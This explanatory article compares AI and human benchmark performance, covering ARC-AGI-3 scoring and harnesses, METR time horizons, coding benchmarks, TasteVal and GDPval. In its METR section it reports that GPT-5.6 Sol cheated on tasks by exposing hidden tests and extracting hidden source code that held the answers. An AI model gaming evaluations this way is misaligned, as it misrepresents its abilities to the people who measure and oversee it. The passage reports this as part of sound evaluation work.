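S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where h is the baseline number of actions and a is the model's. Unfinished levels score 0. An action is anything that affects the game, such as a key press. Reasoning between actions costs nothing.

The baseline comes only from people who completed the level. ARC Prize ranks them by number of actions and uses the median player's count, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. Until April 2026, it used the second-best player's count and capped each level's score at 100% instead of 115%.

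Suppose ten people try a level, and five finish it in 8, 10, 14, 19 and 30 actions. The second-best finisher takes 10 actions, the median finisher takes 14, and a model takes 20.

| Player | Actions | Score with the old baseline (10) | Score with the new baseline (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 8 | 100% | 115% |
| Person B | 10 | 100% | 115% |
| Person C | 14 | 51% | 100% |
| Person D | 19 | 28% | 54% |
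| Person E | 30 | 11% | 22% |
| Model | 20 | (10/20)² = 25% | (14/20)² = 49% |

The model's score almost doubled, even though it played the same moves in both cases. Under the new rule, the five people who finished average 81%, but the average falls to 41% if we include the five who never finished and scored 0. The average human score can therefore be below half on a test that people can solve "100%" of the time.

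Squaring the ratio penalizes inefficiency more heavily. A model that uses twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% rather than 50%. The cap keeps a single shortcut from dominating a game's score, and a model reaches it by using only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The launch paper's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for such games, reports that the official scorer applies the cap after squaring.

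Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. A model that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however quickly it plays them. The final score is the average over all games and cannot exceed 100%.

### Why ARC Prize changed the baseline

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April, about three weeks after the launch. ARC Prize gave two reasons. The first was that luck could affect scores. In at least one level, a player had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong choice ruled out the lowest possible number of actions. The second-best player might have guessed right, and everyone else would lose credit for guessing wrong. The second was that a player could easily beat the baseline on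 every level but one and still score below 100%, because extra efficiency on the other levels earned nothing. Raising the cap to 115% lets strong results on some levels make up for a weaker result on another.

Both are faults whether a person or a model is playing, and ARC Prize corrected them while models still scored below 1%, so the change was not a response to a model's success. ARC Prize reports that the correction raised the scores of people and models by only about half a percentage point, far less than in the example above. Models' scores rose so little partly because they were completing very few levels at the time.

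The change lowered the human standard that a score of 100% represents. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the original rule excluded the best of ten players as a possible outlier and used the second-best. A perfect score now requires a model to do about as well as the median successful player. Neither version measures the best-human threshold, since ten people from San Francisco are unlikely to include the world's best player.

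Some critics think that even the new baseline is too demanding. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 calls the launch comparison of 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers chose the measure to get the result. The baseline does leave out everyone who failed, so 100% is not an average person's score. But this does not explain away the gap in March, because the average tester still scored about 48% by OpenAI's estimate, while the best model scored 0.5%.

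### From under 1% to nearly 100%

Scores rose very quickly in 2026:

| Date | Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

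The semi-private set contains 55 of the private games. ARC Prize uses it to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games leak. The Opus 5 result comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Other companies have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. Because the harness affects scores so much, these results are comparable with Astra's only if the models used the same one. The strongest models now score close to the maximum, but the test still separates them from weaker ones. A DeepSeek model released in October scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

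### What each harness retains

Both of Astra's scores come from the same model playing the same games. The setups differ in what the harness carries over from one action to the next.

Suppose a model presses a key, sees a blue block slide, and concludes in its private reasoning that blocks keep moving until they hit a wall. The Standard harness discards that reasoning after the action but keeps the visible reply, so the model has to work out the rule again on the next turn unless it wrote the rule in its reply. In the version OpenAI examined in July, the harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so a model in a long game could lose its early moves and notes.

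The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and feeds it into the next turn. When the conversation grows too long, a summary replaces the older part, which developers call compaction. The model can therefore build on its earlier conclusions throughout the game. OpenAI says it uses these settings in its own products and that they don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI had already measured the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. With the second setup, it also wrote about a sixth as much text. The estimated human average is 48%. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize later found a similarly large effect when it tested Astra.

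Astra's scores at different reasoning settings also suggest that memory was the main problem. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness. There, it scored 35.2% at "none" but only 17.5% at "low", possibly because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserves.

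### Which comparison each score supports

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 62.7% should therefore be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead puts Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about the harness. The gap between those two scores reflects both the improvement in the model and the effect of the settings.

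A shared interface may still favor some models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's response that official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of interface without some features that Anthropic's interface offered.

The Provider Adapter gives the better comparison with people. Human players remember what they have just worked out without writing it down, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap that people did not. The 99.9% is therefore evidence about Astra combined with the memory features its developer provides. It was the highest score across six reasoning settings, but the lowest was 96.7%, so the choice of setting made little difference.

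In a Provider Adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence that Astra is more efficient than the median person who completes a level on a first attempt. Even the 62.7% score, though well below the baseline, is probably higher than the average tester's, which was an estimated 48% on the easier public games.

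Counting only actions favours a player that thinks for a long time before moving. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a study of the benchmark, notes that the score doesn't penalise a model's internal computation. People had about 20 minutes and no reward for saving moves, so many probably pressed keys just to see what would happen. People paid to use as few actions as possible might do considerably better, but ARC Prize has not published such a test. Even if people and models were equally efficient, they might solve the games in different ways, as *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues.

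ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. The human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad, so comparing them with a model that had these tools would be less fair. ARC Prize therefore attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

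Harnesses built for particular games are even less informative. Before launch, ARC Prize had researchers design harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the skill behind the 97.1% score came from the people who designed the harness.

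### What the runs cost

Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, partly because a model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to repeat it.

ARC Prize estimates that people cost $12.78 per game attempted, based on a $115 session in which they tried about nine games. By that measure, Astra's better run cost about 27 times as much as a person. But people often failed, and if they solve 42% of their attempts, as on the public games, they cost about $14.90 per attempt including the $5 bonuses, or about $35 per solved game. On that basis, Astra's run cost about ten times as much as a person. The ratio would be lower on the private games if people fail more often there, and lower again if the human figure included recruitment and the testing centre.

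ARC Prize also estimated what the energy a participant's brain uses would cost as electricity, at about 0.067 cents per game. Astra's price is hundreds of thousands of times higher, but the two figures aren't comparable, because Astra's price covers computers and the company's other expenses as well as electricity, and the human figure leaves out what a person would have to be paid.

Astra's September result would therefore not count as human-level performance under a definition that requires a machine to be cheaper than people. That may change, because models can get cheaper quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per puzzle, while people received $5 per puzzle plus a fee for attending.

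### ARC Prize's answer to the AGI claim

OpenAI said in its launch post that Astra "saaturates" ARC-AGI-3, and quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". According to TNW, OpenAI also used the score to declare that the era of AGI had begun.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It also said it had made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

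When ARC Prize published its human study, it cited the gap between people and models as evidence against AGI, writing, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It then declined to treat closing that gap as sufficient evidence for AGI. The two positions are consistent, though they may look like a change of standard, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system fails that definition if it learns even simple games much less efficiently than people, but learning those games more efficiently than people would not show that it can do the same with other skills.

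It is also unclear how new the games were to Astra. ARC Prize kept the test games private, but anyone can study the public ones, and a developer can generate many similar games for training. OpenAI says its harness settings don't target the test, but it could still have included such games in the training data. The human testers had never seen an ARC-AGI-3 game before their session, though many had presumably played other video games.

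## Tasks timed on human professionals

The puzzles and games in the ARC-AGI tests take people minutes, but much of the computer work that employers pay for takes hours or days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time skilled humans take to do it. METR uses these times to rate each task's difficulty, not as scores for the model to beat.

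### How METR calculates the horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The researchers first collected 170 tasks that software can mark. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. Longer ones include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).

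METR then paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. For tasks that nobody attempted or completed, METR relies mainly on expert estimates.

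Each model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On its eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

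where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for people, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. METR's software looks for the values of h and β that best fit the model's passes and fails. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so going from 10 to 20 minutes reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 to 20 hours.

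Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original tasks. Its odds of success were therefore 4 to 1 on 27-minute tasks and even on 289-minute tasks, which are 3.42 doublings longer. Over that range, the natural logarithm of the odds falls by ln 4, or 1.39. That is 0.41 per doubling (β is about 0.58), so the odds shrink by about a third each time the task length doubles. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than a 289-minute task, so the odds are e^(−0.41 × 1.73), or 0.49 to 1, and the chance of success is 0.49/1.49, or 33%.

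| Task length for people | Opus 4.5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

These rates are averages over many tasks, and a model's results on individual tasks are more extreme. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

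The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January 2026 essay on the limits of time horizons, one of the original paper's main authors admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The essay also corrects the common misreading that a five-hour horizon means the model works alone for five hours. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

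### Growth since 2019

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12 hours |
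| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

GPT-2's figure comes from the original tasks and the others from a larger suite. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This moved Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320, and it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% while lowering those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The trend therefore became steeper, although most of the models were the same:

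| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old figures for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Forecasts that extend the trend therefore depend heavily on which rate they use.

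METR has more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because errors tend to affect all models alike. For example, if the sample contains easy eight-hour tasks, every model's horizon rises. But each doubling of the horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

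Leading models went through that easy range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably made progress look faster than it was. The easy range cannot explain the growth since then, because all of it was above 30 minutes. The increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes took nine months, a doubling about every 113 days.

### The March 2026 correction

In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR explained an error in its earlier calculations. The software had penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near or beyond the longest ones, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table's figures for models up to Opus 4.5 predate the correction, but the 12-hour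 figure for Opus 4.6 includes it.

With a logistic curve, failures on very short tasks can lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon. The curve predicts that such a model will almost never fail these tasks, so it becomes shallower to fit the failures that do occur. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Other reasonable curves reduce recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

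A few tasks can also change the result greatly. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

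### Above 16 hours

According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR's suite has none longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond the data to estimate where the model's success rate falls to 50%, and small changes in the method shift that estimate by many hours. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

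The next model that METR reported on had a further problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. On some tasks it submitted code that revealed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives three horizons, depending on how the attempts with cheating count:

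| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

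METR's next major update came in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined public models on skills that could speed up AI research, and concluded that those skills were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

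### What the human times represent

METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The rest have estimated times, and METR's comparison of estimates with measured times suggests that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours could therefore take four. The longest estimates in a noisy set are more likely to be too high than too low. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR considers that calculation very uncertain. When METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, recent horizons fell by only 10–15%.

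These errors matter less for the long-run trend than for recent changes in the growth rate, because the longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. If METR's estimates for long tasks are systematically too high, models that have just begun to complete those tasks will appear to have accelerated more than they did.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* objects that a leading model's result can rest on very few tasks. The original suite had 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours and on none at two to four hours, and from these results the curve gave a horizon of 59 minutes. METR has since added tasks, but Opus 4.6's horizon drops when the public tasks are excluded, which shows that the problem has moved to longer tasks.

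Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the people METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its researchers' peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals, mostly from leading universities, and accepts that top engineers would be faster. The people timed also lacked an employee's knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real software issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' success rates on these issues matched what the contractors' times predicted. A model with a one-hour horizon could therefore easily fail at a repair that takes a maintainer 10 minutes, because the same repair might take a contractor between 50 minutes and three hours.

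METR says a two-hour task should mean one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. The horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to work a company might send to an outsider, but it greatly overstates how much of an experienced employee's day a model could take over.

The times also leave out failed attempts. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks (51%), and METR set task lengths from those successes alone. METR argues that many of the failures were unrelated to the task's difficulty. But a model that passes half of its attempts may not be doing much worse than the professionals METR hired. A 50% horizon of five hours therefore cannot show whether the model is better or worse than people at five-hour tasks. That comparison would require people's success rates on the same tasks under the same time limit.

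METR's tasks are tidier than most real work because they are self-contained, have clear goals and don't require cooperation with anyone. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the person works, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, which supports METR's estimate of how fast they are improving but not its estimate of how long a task they can do. METR later found that models do substantially worse when their work is marked on overall quality as well as by automatic tests.

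The type of task matters even more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes for visual computer use.

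In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their employees' use of AI. He finds much shorter time horizons on real work inside these companies, and slower growth at OpenAI between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Some of the gap in horizons is expected because the people in the comparison already know their projects well. Their familiarity does not explain the slower growth, which is the more serious challenge to METR's trend, though the growth data cover only a few months.

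A 50% success rate would not count as competence in most jobs. METR agrees, and notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. But nobody can reliably measure horizons at such high success rates. The formula would put Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR estimates that a reliable measurement would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

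### Coding and cyber tests without human scores

Some well-known coding tests have no human baseline to compare with a model's score. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems from open-source projects. For each one, a model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Human programmers had already fixed every problem, so people collectively score 100%, but nobody has tested how many a new group of programmers can solve.

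The problems come with estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the project would need. Kwa and colleagues used these to calculate horizons and found a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the estimates may be too short for the easier problems, because contractors without experience of a project would take longer. If so, using estimated instead of measured times makes progress look about twice as fast.

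The answer checks have faults too. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. These make up 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly could still score well below 100%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

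SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and harder problems from the company Scale AI, also lacks a human baseline. Correct solutions can also fail its hidden tests if a test requires something that the problem description leaves out. A high score on either benchmark shows that a model can repair software, but not that it does so better than a professional.

The UK AI Security Institute uses estimates of how long humans would take to complete computer-security tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. This lets it track the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, and it does not have to pay specialists to attempt every task. If its estimates vary as much as METR's, a task rated at eight hours could take a specialist between two and 32 hours. The method can still show that models are improving quickly, but a claim that a model outperforms specialists would require the specialists'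 own results.

### People and models with equal budgets

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, compares people and models directly. It consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster or training a better small model. Each problem is scored on a continuous scale. The human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

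The ranking depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The researchers divided the time into separate attempts and took the best result, so the 32-hour human score was the best of four eight-hour attempts. The agents could write and test code much faster, but people gained more from additional time.

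Newer models have reached or passed the average expert on at least some RE-Bench problems. METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 met it in every attempt on three problems and in 86% of attempts on a fourth. Opus 4.5 had met it in between 0% and 50% of attempts on the same four. These results don't show how the models compare with the experts' best results, and RE-Bench's problems are public.

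*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set a higher human standard and kept its eight tasks secret. It tested "experimental research taste", meaning skill at deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. The tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models. A participant, either a person or a model, describes each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it and reports the result. Using the same agent for every participant stops differences in coding skill from deciding the outcome.

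Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford. The experts were paid to read about the field beforehand for 4 to 16 hours. Each then had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, to be used within 120 hours. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

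The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it did better than the experts even at the lower end of the interval. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been no better than the experts.

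This is strong evidence that Opus 5.5 outperformed typical specialists at these tasks. The best of about three experts is a higher standard than an average, but a lower one than the best-human threshold, since stronger researchers probably exist. The figure of 2.3 is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then converted the scores using Opus 5.0's results against the experts.

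Opus 5.5 and the people had equal computing budgets, but an average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for a person, mostly in pay. Spending more on the model might widen its lead. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.0 did better when it used more computing to think between experiments, although the gain was not statistically significant in the most expensive setup.

Models' efficiency has improved faster than their final results. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of the computing used, have doubled every 14.6 months. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that did not already exist in the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions.

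The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Like METR's tasks, these give quick, reliable feedback that researchers often lack. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that hid the scoring method and gave no scores during the work. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts did not attempt these versions, and they might also have needed more computing without a score to guide them.

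## Finished work judged against professionals

A computer can check whether a program runs faster, but much office work produces a report, spreadsheet or drawing with no single correct form. To compare AI systems with people at this work, researchers usually ask someone to judge the finished product. The result depends on who judges, what the AI's work has to match and how the researchers count ties.

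### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and mechanical engineering. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (the GDP in the test's name). Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those where at least 60% of tasks were digital.

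Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished product the professional made. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

The published results come from a subset of 220 tasks. An expert in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, which took over an hour per comparison. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Experts could sometimes guess which work came from an AI. For example, OpenAI's models used many dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

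The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which experts rate the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate in the first results, 47.6%. It did best on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. OpenAI later reported rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI runs the test and has an interest in the outcome, though the first results it published ranked a competitor's model above its own.

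### Wins, ties and losses

When some comparisons end in ties, an AI with a win-or-tie rate of 50% loses more often than it wins. Suppose experts prefer the AI's work in 30% of comparisons, prefer the professional's in 50% and call the other 20% ties. The AI's work then counts as "as good or better" half of the time. With the same share of ties, a competitor exactly as good as the professional would win 40% and lose 40%, giving it a win-or-tie rate of 60%.

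| Way of counting | This AI | An equally good competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and ties | 50% | 60% |
| Wins only | 30% | 40% |
| Wins plus half of the ties | 40% | 50% |
| Wins among comparisons that had a winner | 37.5% | 50% |

A model therefore equals the professionals on the win-or-tie measure when it scores 50% plus half the share of ties. Opus 4.1 was below that level regardless of the number of ties, because the professional won 52.4% of the comparisons outright. GPT-5.4 lost only 17%, so it won more often than it lost unless more than 66% of the comparisons were ties. This is strong evidence that experts preferred its work to the professionals' overall on these tasks.

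However, experts often disagree, and two of them gave the same verdict in 71% of cases. Disagreement pulls the results towards an even split, which makes the weaker side look better than it is. Ignoring ties, suppose the AI's work is really better on 20% of tasks and each expert independently picks the wrong deliverable 18% of the time. Two such experts would agree about 70% of the time, and the AI would appear to win on 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18, or 31%, of tasks. Likewise, a model that is clearly better than the professionals would appear less far ahead than it is.

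A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the new ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of all the new ratings were "catastrophic", for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better. In most of the rest, the expert rated the work usable but weaker than the professional's.

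The time a model saves is much smaller than its speed suggests, because someone has to check its work. If a professional reviews the model's deliverable and redoes the task whenever it is worse than their own, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the professional's own time and w the model's win rate. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a win rate of 39%. Review took 109 minutes and the task itself 404. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, so a model that works 90 times faster than a professional makes the professional only 1.12 times faster. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed them down. The formula assumes that every losing deliverable needs redoing from scratch, which is too pessimistic for the many that were usable.

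### Ratings without a human competitor

Expert grading is expensive, so the company Artificial Analysis runs a cheaper version called GDPval-AA. It gives models OpenAI's public tasks, has another AI model choose the better of two deliverables, and turns the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

Like the chess ratings in Game Arena, Artificial Analysis's ratings don't measure human parity, because no professional's work is included in the comparisons. If one model beats another nine times out of ten, the gap between their ratings is the same whether both always lose to a professional or always win. To compare models with people, Artificial Analysis would have to include the professionals' deliverables and use judges that can recognise professional quality.

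### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether finished work, such as a logo or a floor plan, is good enough for a client to accept. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, bought past projects from freelancers on the website Upwork and added a few from elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects, including 3D models, architectural drawings, animated videos, audio editing and data analysis. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and half cost $200 or less.

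The AI receives the client's brief and input files. Evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's on a three-point scale: not acceptable to a reasonable client, acceptable and as good as the freelancer's, or better than the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work gets one of the two higher ratings.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
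| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

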